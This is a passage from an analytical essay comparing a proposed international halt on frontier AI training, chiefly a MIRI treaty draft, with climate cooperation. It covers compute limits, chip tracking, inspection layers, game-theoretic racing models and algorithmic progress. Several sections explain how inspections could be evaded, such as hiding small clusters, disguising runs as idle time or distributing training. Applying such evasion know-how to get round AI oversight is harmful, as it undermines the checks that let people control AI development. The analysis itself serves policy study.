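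The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the computing it planned to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considered safe, even above 10²⁴ operations.

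Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, or two years at the higher rate the MIRI team assumes. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. Companies could keep their chips and go on serving customers with existing models, but the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

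Governments would register the largest clusters first, taking charge of those with more than 10,000 H100s (or the equivalent in other chips) on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The MIRI team expects the remaining clusters to take up to two years, although the treaty's text requires countries to locate every covered cluster within 120 days. A hidden cluster of 90 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations well within those two years, in about 11 months or, on the team's assumption, just over four.

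This gap would matter less if 10²⁴ operations were too few to produce a dangerous model. The MIRI team thinks they are too few with the methods of 2025, and it chose a low limit partly to allow for better methods. If the team is right, a single violation just above the limit would be a warning that the system had failed but would not cause a catastrophe.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the treaty. At each facility, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work. If inspectors could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

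The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods would let developers do more with fewer chips. It would forbid work that greatly improved general-purpose AI or made it much cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips or ways to spread training across many small sites. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The MIRI team cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. But the team concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might explore a different approach to AI unnoticed.

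A country that suspected another could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would also use spies and satellites, but inspectors would have no right of entry in the cases that probably matter most.

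If a country or company kept trying to build superintelligence, other countries could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, attack its data centres. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The team admits that governments are not yet willing to adopt any of this. Even advocates of a halt think it would take a treaty covering chip factories, data centres and researchers' careers, whereas in the original argument somebody could simply tell a few specialists to stop.

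### Checking chips that inspectors know about

Koopmanschap and Barten divided checking a halt into three tasks: watching the chips in monitored facilities, bringing every new chip into such a facility, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They compared eight proposals, including the MIRI treaty and Aguirre's caps, and found that most attention had gone to the first task. Two proposals, including Aguirre's, had no methods for the third. They concluded that the first two tasks would remain feasible as the limit fell, but the third would fail.

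Watching known chips is the easiest of these tasks in principle, because inspectors can cut off the power if necessary. Letting permitted work continue makes it harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method similar to a financial audit. The chips' owner keeps a record of what they have done, and inspectors rerun a sample of that work on a computer both sides trust. The inspectors then check whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a forbidden training run.

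This kind of accounting has to be far more exact for a low limit than for a high one. Suppose inspectors are checking a data centre with 100,000 chips over 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take up 29% of its capacity, which the owner would find hard to explain away. A run of 10²⁴ would take up only 0.3%, which the owner might pass off as faults and idle time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring to still work under a lower limit because inspectors would watch each chip individually. Watching each chip would solve the problem, but it requires much more than auditing a data centre's total use.

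Another method limits the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights. Running a finished model mostly requires them to send and receive text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. However, 128 chips can already reach 10²⁴ operations in 100 days at the speed the MIRI team assumes, so the method is better suited to a higher limit.

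A server might also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places could narrow the location further. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think that chips need better protection against this before countries can rely on them.

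Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they described needed years of development. Little had changed by April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of various hardware methods. Most of the methods best suited to a treaty still needed research, and the ones that were ready were of limited use for one. Physical access can make up for some of these gaps, since inspectors who can enter a data centre and count the chips do not need the chips to report their location. But governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to buildings that hold trade secrets and perhaps military secrets.

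Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining several methods so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. They identify six layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of its work | Countries may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the owner's account | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
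| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether the chips did more work than the owner declared | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | People may lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal secret projects | Other countries find the evidence hard to verify |

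The first three of these layers rely on technology that engineers have yet to finish or test fully. The last three could start almost immediately, but nobody knows how often they would catch a violation. Baker and colleagues designed the system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, far more than the 290 chips that could break the MIRI limit.

### Finding hidden chips

Even a perfect check on declared chips would not reveal chips that a country keeps elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a way to record all data entering and leaving a known cluster, but explicitly leaves undeclared chips to other work.

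As an outsider, Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. It traced far more of the chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them by following sales. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. One per cent of those 3.4 million chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

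Governments could do better than Epoch AI because they can demand sales records, interview the technicians who install cooling systems and offer rewards for information. They would probably find most chips that private owners had hidden within their borders. But if a government cheated by running a secret data centre itself, other countries would have to find it from outside.

Satellites help only if the site is large. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. These buildings are identifiable mostly by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 290 chips would use about 0.3 megawatts, roughly as much as a supermarket, and the owner could put it in an ordinary building. It would also need few staff, so fewer people might disclose it.

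Because of this, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. This works well for chips made after a treaty starts, but sales records for older chips may be incomplete, and some have been smuggled. A determined state could also spread its training over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that no single method would defeat this tactic, though several together could expose it.

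The MIRI team expects a cluster of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and one of 10,000 probably easy too. It is unsure about 1,000, and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100. If a dangerous system needs 10²⁶ operations, a cheat who wanted it in 100 days would have to hide 29,000 chips. Other countries would have a good chance of noticing a cluster that size. If the system needs only 10²⁴, they might well miss the cluster. In either case, a cheat with more time could use fewer chips.

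### How countries check CO2

CO2 has far more sources than AI has developers. Yet officials can estimate emissions from the amount of fuel burned, without inspecting each car or boiler, because nearly all the carbon in a fuel turns into CO2 when it burns. Each tonne of carbon combines with oxygen from the air to form about 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so burning a tonne of coal that is 65% carbon emits about 2.4 tonnes of CO2.

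Statisticians estimate CO2 emissions by multiplying the amount of each fuel burned by its carbon content. They can get most of the figures from mines, refineries, ports and tax offices. Checking AI is similar in that supplies are easier to follow than users. But the statisticians do not need to know what a fuel was used for, because a tonne of coal gives off the same amount of CO2 whether it heats a hospital or powers a casino. With AI chips the use matters, and detecting that a chip is drawing power and giving off heat does not show whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

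Fuel statistics can be wrong. In 2015, revised figures showed that China had burned up to 17% more coal in some years than it had reported. Satellites provide a partial check by measuring how much sunlight CO2 in the air absorbs. In *Quantifying CO2 Emissions From Individual Power Plants From Space* (2017), Ray Nassar and colleagues used NASA's OCO-2 satellite to estimate the daily emissions of a few American coal plants, and came within 17% of the reported figures. Satellites cannot pick out single cars or boilers, and clouds often block their view. Emissions from clearing forests are harder to check than those from fuel, because they depend on how much carbon the trees and soil held.

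Monitoring stations provide a further check on the world total by measuring how fast the concentration of CO2 in the air is rising. If countries together hid a large share of their emissions for many years, the concentration would rise faster than their reported emissions could explain. Small errors would not show up, because the amount of CO2 that land and oceans absorb varies from year to year. A global average also could not show which countries had lied, because the gas mixes around the world too quickly.

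Climate policy can tolerate such errors. If the world failed to count 5% of its fossil emissions for a year, the missing 1.9 billion tonnes or so of CO2 would cause less than a thousandth of a degree of warming. The 290 chips that could break MIRI's limit are about one in every 70,000 of the world's frontier AI chips. Even if a dangerous system needed 10²⁶ operations, a cheat could build it in 100 days with 0.14% of the world's supply. Inspectors would have to account for AI chips much more precisely than any country accounts for its CO2.

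## The incentive to break ranks and the value of partial compliance

A halt needs much more complete compliance than decarbonisation does, because a single developer that breaks it might build the system it forbids. But the temptation to break a halt depends on how dangerous AI seems. Developers who fear it enough would rather stop, as long as they trust their rivals to stop too. By contrast, a country can fully accept climate science and still gain by burning coal while others cut back.

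### Two dilemmas that start alike

act65, who used the two fishing fleets to illustrate the prisoner's dilemma, thinks climate change and AGI begin as the same kind of game. In the short run, a country does best if it goes on polluting while others pay to cut their emissions, and a developer does best if it races while its rival holds back. act65 argues that climate change later becomes a different game and AGI does not. The table ranks the outcomes for one of two players from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

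| What the players do | Climate, short run | Climate, long run | AGI, short and long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| You break ranks, the other holds back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both break ranks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back, the other breaks ranks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On this account, damage eventually builds up until a stable climate is worth more to each country than anything it could gain by polluting alone. Each then wants to hold back if it expects the other to, and to pollute if it expects the other to pollute. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Neither country has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other to hold back.

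act65 expects no such change with AGI. Overfishing empties the sea and so shrinks the reward for overfishing, but a developer with a lead in AI can use it to get further ahead. Countries make climate decisions repeatedly over decades and can punish one another for cheating, while the first developer to build AGI might settle the contest for good. Everyone can also see an empty fishery, but a rival's progress and safety failures are largely invisible.

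act65 also ranks the outcomes for humanity as a whole. Mutual restraint on AGI is best for humanity but only second best for each player, who would prefer to race alone. The winner might gain permanent military security and most of the income from automated work. People dispute whether AGI would deliver either, but leaders will race for these rewards if they believe in them.

### Why damage alone does not end free-riding

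Free-riding has continued even though damage from warming has mounted for decades. act65's tables leave out much of the reason because they have only two players.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each country can pay $60 billion to cut its emissions, and that each country's cut saves the world $200 billion in damage, shared equally. In a world of two countries, a country that cuts saves itself $100 billion, so it cuts whatever the other does. In a world of ten, it saves itself only $20 billion, so it does not cut, although all ten would be far better off if they all did. If the damage doubles, the country saves itself $40 billion, which is still less than the cost of cutting. If the damage more than triples, the saving exceeds the cost, so the country cuts whatever the others do. In each case its best choice is the same whatever the others do, whereas in an assurance game it would want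 to cut only if others did.

act65's long-run ranking holds only if something makes a country's own cuts more worthwhile when others cut too. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett writes, for example, that once enough countries have adopted a new technology, the rest may gain by adopting it too. Penalties for staying out can have the same effect. In a review of one of Barrett's books, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) explains that once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, it restricted trade with those that had not.

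Without such arrangements, action by some countries can make free-riding more attractive to others. Barrett points out that when one group of countries cuts its emissions, polluting industries in other countries gain an advantage, and emissions there rise.

Falling costs solve the problem in another way. If the price of cutting emissions fell from $60 billion to below $20 billion, each of the ten countries would cut out of self-interest. The spread of solar power looks more like a response to falling costs than a result of countries learning to trust one another. act65 is therefore too hopeful that mounting damage will turn climate change into an assurance game.

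### When racing stops paying

act65 may also be too gloomy about AGI, though others share the gloom. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because the incentive to break out of it would be too great. He asked how climate treaties had gone, since they seemed to him a "dramatically easier problem". Hunter Ash, another sceptic, wrote in 2026 that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. With AGI, he said, building the system and firing it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He thought restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom was well above 50%.

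*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and replies that they model the race as the wrong game, because a winner who loses control of the system gets no prize. If losing control is likely enough, a developer whose rival has stopped would rather stop too.

In an invented example, two developers value mutual restraint at 60, winning alone at 100, both racing at 50, losing at 10 and catastrophe at 0. When the danger is low, a lone racer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a joint race has a 30% chance, because haste makes both sides careless. When the danger is high, the chances are 50% and 60%. Racing alone at low danger is then worth 80% of 100, or 80, and the other figures follow in the same way.

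| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger: hold back | 60 | 8 |
| Low danger: race | 80 | 35 |
| High danger: hold back | 60 | 5 |
| High danger: race | 50 | 20 |

When the danger is low, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is high, each side does best by matching its rival, racing only if the rival races, which makes it an assurance game. With these values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when a lone racer's chance of causing a catastrophe passes 40%.

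The post gives a general formula for the crossover:

*q* = *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Here *W* is how much better winning is than mutual restraint, and *D* is how much worse catastrophe is. In the invented example, *W* is 40 and *D* is 60, so the crossover is 40%. If *D* equals *W*, the crossover is 50%, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and to 1% if *D* is 99 times *W*.

A developer above the crossover still needs some trust in the rival. In the high-danger example, holding back is the better bet only if the developer thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to hold back too. If the chances of catastrophe were 80% and 85% instead, 12% would be enough. The formula leaves out how bad it is to lose, because losing is no threat to a developer who is sure the rival will stop. But it matters to a developer who is unsure. If losing were worth 0 instead of 10 in the high-danger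 example, the developer would need to be 67% confident. Fear of losing can therefore make a developer insist on better inspections even when it gives no reason to break a halt that everyone else is keeping.

The post assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Its author adds in the comments that if a loser's system could cause one too, restraint might be the better choice even against a rival who races. In the high-danger example, this would be true only if joining the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 50% to more than 90%.

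Restraint holds only if both players are worried. If one puts the danger at the low level and the other at the high level, the less worried player will race whatever the other does, and the more worried player, knowing this, will race too.

The post also argues that leaders of AI companies already fear AI enough for an agreement to work. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". A 10% chance is enough to make an agreement preferable to racing only for someone who considers catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader pointed out that a leader who would otherwise die of old age might see victory as a chance to live more or less for ever, which would raise the level of risk needed. These leaders are still building AI, but that does not show which game they are in, because players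 in an assurance game also race if they distrust each other.

act65 makes much the same concession. Racing makes it harder to solve alignment, so the reward for racing alone may not be real, and the dilemma lasts only as long as the players believe they can race and win. act65 and the post therefore disagree mainly about what leaders believe and how they value the outcomes. Clear evidence that powerful systems escape their makers' control could make a halt much more stable. Evidence of worse warming does less for climate policy, because a country can accept it and still free-ride.

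The type of game matters because governments are better at some kinds of cooperation than others. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a paper by Barrett, reports that states struggle to enforce agreements but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

### Slower development and repeated choices

Two models from the research organisation RAND treat the same problem as a contest between countries. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and hurrying while neglecting safety. They assume one of the countries will build it, so the model is about slowing down, a milder step than a halt.

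Suppose that coming first is worth 100 points and coming second 40, and that a country that hurries while the other does not has an 80% chance of coming first. Hurrying then raises its chance from 50% to 80%, which is worth 18 points (30% of the 60-point difference). If a hurried system would do each country more than 18 points of harm on average, neither wants to hurry as long as the other doesn't. If it would do less harm than that, both hurry.

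Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to hurry in every later round if the other hurries once. Suppose the harm from a hurried system is 10, which is too small to deter either country from hurrying in a single round. In a round without AGI, each country earns 5 if both keep to the normal pace and 4 if both hurry, while a country that hurries alone earns 7. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the threat is enough to keep both at the normal pace. If the chance is 90%, each does better by hurrying immediately.

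This partly answers act65's point that AGI allows no repeated rounds. There may be no more rounds after AGI, but countries can go through many before it. The threat also works only if each country notices when the other starts to hurry.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repetition. In his model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. But Root also finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

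### How a race affects safety

Developers can also choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team sets its own level of safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

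When nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, the risk of disaster is

1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The number of teams is *n*. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill varies at random between 0 and *μ*, so a high *μ* means that skill matters more to the result than cutting corners.

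With *μ* at 1 and enmity at its highest, the risk is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins. With ten equal teams, each has only a 10% chance of winning, so it has less to lose by being careless. If enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

If every team knows every other team's skill, the risk for two bitter rivals rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that know they are close in skill take more risks. Inspections could have this effect if they showed how advanced each developer was, but to verify a halt, they would only need to show whether developers had stopped.

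The model also gives some idea of what a partial halt would achieve. If nobody knows any team's skill, cutting the number of teams from ten to five lowers the risk from 90% to 80%, and cutting it to two lowers the risk to 50%. If everyone knows every team's skill, the result depends on which teams stop, because the leader chooses its safety level according to its lead over the second team. At the highest enmity, its safety level equals that lead.

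Suppose three bitter rivals have skills of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so the risk is 70%. If the last team stops, nothing changes. If the second team stops, the leader can be much more careful, and the risk drops to 20%. If the leader stops, the second team takes over with a lead of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. But if the last team's skill were 0.65, the risk would rise to 95% if the leader stopped, because the two remaining teams would be closely matched.

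In this model, partial compliance looks useful but unreliable. No team can stay out, and Abraham and colleagues note that the model does not explain why teams invest in the first place. It also leaves out time, so it cannot measure any benefit from a partial halt that only delays AGI.

### Total effort and weakest links

Barrett's classification of global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it has paid for them, explains why partial compliance is worth more for climate than for AI. Some goods need only a single best effort because one country can supply them for everyone, as in Anomaly's example of a missile system that could divert an asteroid. In an aggregate-effort problem, the result depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. In a weakest-link problem, it depends on whoever contributes least. Disease eradication is a weakest-link problem because an infection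 that survives in one country can spread to the rest.

Cutting CO2 is an aggregate-effort problem. Anomaly remarks that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much, so other countries can make the necessary cuts without them. If ten countries emit equal amounts and one refuses to cut, the other nine can still deliver 90% of the cuts. If industry moves to the tenth country and raises its emissions by a fifth, the net cut is still 88%.

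Stopping warming completely is harder than slowing it, because one large emitter can keep the world from reaching net zero unless others remove the CO2 it emits. But if today's emissions came equally from ten emitters and nine of them stopped, the tenth would warm the planet by only about 0.002°C a year, and the nine would have gained most of what they wanted.

A halt is closer to a weakest-link problem. If nine of ten developers stop and the tenth builds an uncontrollable superintelligence, the nine have only delayed it. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* also has a chapter on mutual restraint, where states agree on what they ought not to do. A halt would be an agreement of that sort, but a single violation could defeat it.

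Weakest-link problems are not always the hardest to solve. In a paper for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett says that countries usually find it easier to supply an all-or-nothing good, such as eradicating a disease, than one that comes in degrees, such as cutting emissions. According to figures he cites, eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it would have, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating, but the campaign still came close to failing.

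The last developer outside a halt would be in a similar position only if it feared AI enough. A developer that feared it less would have no competitors, and so its best chance of winning. The high-danger and low-danger cases in the invented example differ in this way.

Barrett also thinks that goods are easier to supply when fewer countries share them, which supports part of the case for a halt. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the lakes they share and one goes back to polluting, the other has a good reason to do the same, so its threat to retaliate is credible. In a larger group, countries that retaliated by giving up would often hurt themselves. For example, other countries were willing to implement the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, even after the United States stayed out.

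A halt that depended mainly on the United States and China would resemble the agreement on the lakes. Each could credibly threaten to resume if the other did, since when danger is high, racing against a rival who is also racing is worth 20 and holding back only 5. But the threat would not deter a country that expects to finish in secret, or a third developer that never signed.

### How long a halt might last

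A halt becomes more fragile as the number of developers grows. Suppose each of *n* developers has a 2% chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody breaks it in ten years is then 0.98 to the power of 10*n*. Nobody knows the true yearly chance, so the table also shows the result for 0.2%.

| Number of developers | No breach in ten years if each has a 2% yearly chance | No breach in ten years if each has a 0.2% yearly chance |
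|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 96% |
| 5 | 36% | 90% |
| 8 | 20% | 85% |
| 20 | 2% | 67% |

The MIRI team's 2025 list of frontier developers has eight companies. If each had a 2% chance per year of breaking a halt, at least one would probably do so within ten years, although each would have an 82% chance of complying throughout. With twenty developers, cutting each one's yearly chance to 0.2%, which inspections and penalties might do, would help more than reducing their number to five.

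The calculation is too pessimistic if breaches tend to happen together. In the extreme case, developers break the halt only when a shared crisis, such as a war, makes all of them do so. If the chance of such a crisis is 2% a year, the halt has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, whether it covers five developers or 5,000. Barrett observes that countries seldom decide independently whether to join a treaty. After the United States declined to ratify Kyoto, Australia stayed out and Canada hesitated before joining. A halt with firm American and Chinese support might therefore hold better than the table suggests. But if either country left, many others might follow, and the world would go from a halt to a full race.

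It is also too pessimistic if some breaches are harmless. A company several years behind might break the rules and still fail to build anything dangerous before inspectors caught it. If only five of the twenty developers could do serious harm in that time, the relevant figure is 36%. This is more reassuring early in a halt than later, because a company that cheats for years can catch up with leaders that have stopped. The MIRI team's estimates of a few months to a couple of years suggest that governments would not have long to find the cheating company.

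Even a halt that eventually fails may be worth having. If each developer had a 2% chance of breaking it in any year, a halt would last about ten years on average with five developers and about three with twenty. If safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in some of Bostrom's calculations, a 50% risk would fall to 36% after three years and 17% after ten. Research might go more slowly while nobody was building new systems to study. A climate agreement that collapses has a more certain benefit, because the CO2 that countries avoided emitting stays out of the air unless someone later burns extra fuel to make up for it.

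A reader of Barten's 2020 post feared that a partial halt would leave the field to reckless developers. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a reckless one has a 50% chance, and each is equally likely to win the race. If the careful developer drops out, the overall risk rises from 35% to 50%, and safety research at the same pace would need nearly three and a half years to bring it back down. A partial halt would make people safer only if it delayed the reckless developer by longer than that. This is unlikely if the halt merely removes a competitor, but more plausible if it also restricts the supply of chips.

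### The most optimistic developer decides

A developer might also break a halt because it believes doing so would be good for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good, any of whom could carry out a plan alone. If the plan is harmful and their judgements vary, whoever overrates it most may go ahead, and the chance that someone will do so rises with the size of the group.

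In their model, the plan's true value is −1, and each person's estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16% chance of mistaking the plan for a good one. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% in a group of four, 75% in a group of eight and 97% in a group of twenty. Taking the profit out of AGI would therefore not be enough to stop people from building it, because an idealist who expected it to cure every disease might still try.

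Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He first resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A developer who breaks a halt because a rival seems about to do so could make the same mistake.

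Climate policy has this problem too, but mainly with geoengineering. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and the whole planet cools. By contrast, a country that misjudges the case for cutting emissions mostly affects its own share of the cuts.

People who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by asking, before they act, whether the plan would still look good if everyone else had judged it bad. In another version of the model, in which plans are as likely to be good as bad, a person should act only if they estimate the plan's value at above 0.54 when one other person could act, and above 1 when three others could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects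 every kind of agent. But developers can make this correction only if they doubt their own judgement, and those surest that AGI will be safe are the least likely to doubt it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that people can keep their own views of a plan but leave the decision to the group or to one person in it. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, though the researchers prefer to rely on laws and institutions. A law against building AGI would remove that bias among developers within one country, but no institution has similar authority over governments.

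*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, the historical record does not support a general rule of conformity. This is a good reason not to let the majority veto every new idea, but a weaker reason to let one developer risk extinction, because a good record with mistakes that people survived is little evidence about a mistake that would kill everyone.

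The curse can also keep a halt from starting. Bostrom and colleagues point out that one member can block a plan that needs everyone's agreement, as when a country vetoes a UN Security Council resolution. If a halt needed the agreement of every country with a capable developer, the government that most underrated the danger could stop it. The other governments could start without the doubters, but they would then have to deny them chips or persuade them to join before the doubters' developers caught up.

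## Whether restraint gets easier or harder with time

As technology improves, fossil fuels become easier to give up, but a halt to AI development becomes easier to break. Cheaper solar panels give people less reason to burn coal. Better training methods let a developer build a given AI system with fewer chips, which leaves inspectors less to find. A halt could therefore be easier than decarbonisation in its first year but harder by its twentieth. How soon that would happen depends on how fast AI methods improved during the halt, and estimates of that rate vary widely.

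### Learning curves for clean technology

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time a factory's total output doubled. Solar panels have followed a similar learning curve. Their price has fallen by about 20% for each doubling of the total capacity ever installed, according to Our World in Data. At that rate, ten doublings, which multiply the total by about 1,000, reduce the price to 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its starting level. Panels cost $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation.

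The International Renewable Energy Agency publishes figures for solar power, the research company BloombergNEF for batteries and the IEA for electric cars:

| | Earlier | More recent |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from a new large solar farm, per kilowatt-hour | $0.417 (2010) | $0.043 (2024) |
| World solar capacity | About 40 gigawatts (2010) | About 1,860 gigawatts (2024) |
| Lithium-ion battery pack, per kilowatt-hour of storage | More than $1,000 (2010) | $108 (2025) |
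| Electric cars sold in a year | 3 million (2020) | More than 17 million (2024) |

Coal, oil and gas have not followed such a curve. Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, found that the prices of these fuels swing widely but, after inflation, are roughly what they were a century ago. Engineers have become better at extracting the fuels, but companies have used up many of the easiest deposits.

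Cheaper solar panels sell better, so a learning curve does not prove that making more panels lowers their price. Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies and found that a rule based on total production did only slightly better than one based on the passage of time. If production lowers prices, each country that buys early makes decarbonisation easier for the rest, whereas if time alone lowered them, countries could wait for clean technology to get cheaper.

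So far, cheap clean technology has done more to slow the growth of emissions than to cut them. Fossil CO2 emissions are about 15% higher than in 2010, although solar power now costs a tenth as much. The Global Carbon Project expects a 0.4% fall in 2026, which is smaller than the projection's margin of error. Technical progress has also helped the fossil fuel industry, most obviously through fracking, which made large American deposits of oil and gas profitable.

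Some sectors still have no cheap low-carbon substitute. A kilogram of jet fuel holds about 12 kilowatt-hours of energy and a kilogram of good battery cells about 0.3, so batteries cannot power a long flight. Cleaner jet fuels cost much more and make up less than 1% of what airlines burn. Limestone loses 44% of its weight as CO2 when a cement works heats it, however clean the source of heat. Most new steel comes from furnaces that use coal to strip oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen can do this too, but it usually costs more.

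Decarbonisation may therefore get harder again near the end, when these are the main sectors left. But countries are unlikely to lose the progress they have already made. The owner of a solar farm has free fuel and no reason to go back to coal, whereas a developer that has stopped building AI could still gain by starting again.

### How fast AI training gets cheaper

As algorithms become more efficient, the training compute needed for a given result falls each year. Researchers agree that it falls quickly, but their estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things.

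In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed the scores of more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. They fitted a formula in which a model does better if it is larger or trains on more data, and each passing year has the same effect as an increase in both. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval was roughly 5 to 14 months, or a yearly reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. This estimate covers only the main training run on text, not later training.

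Most tests stop being useful within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is how strongly capability responds to compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But *k* rests on only twelve models. Using one Llama family alone gives a factor of 4 and using another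 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

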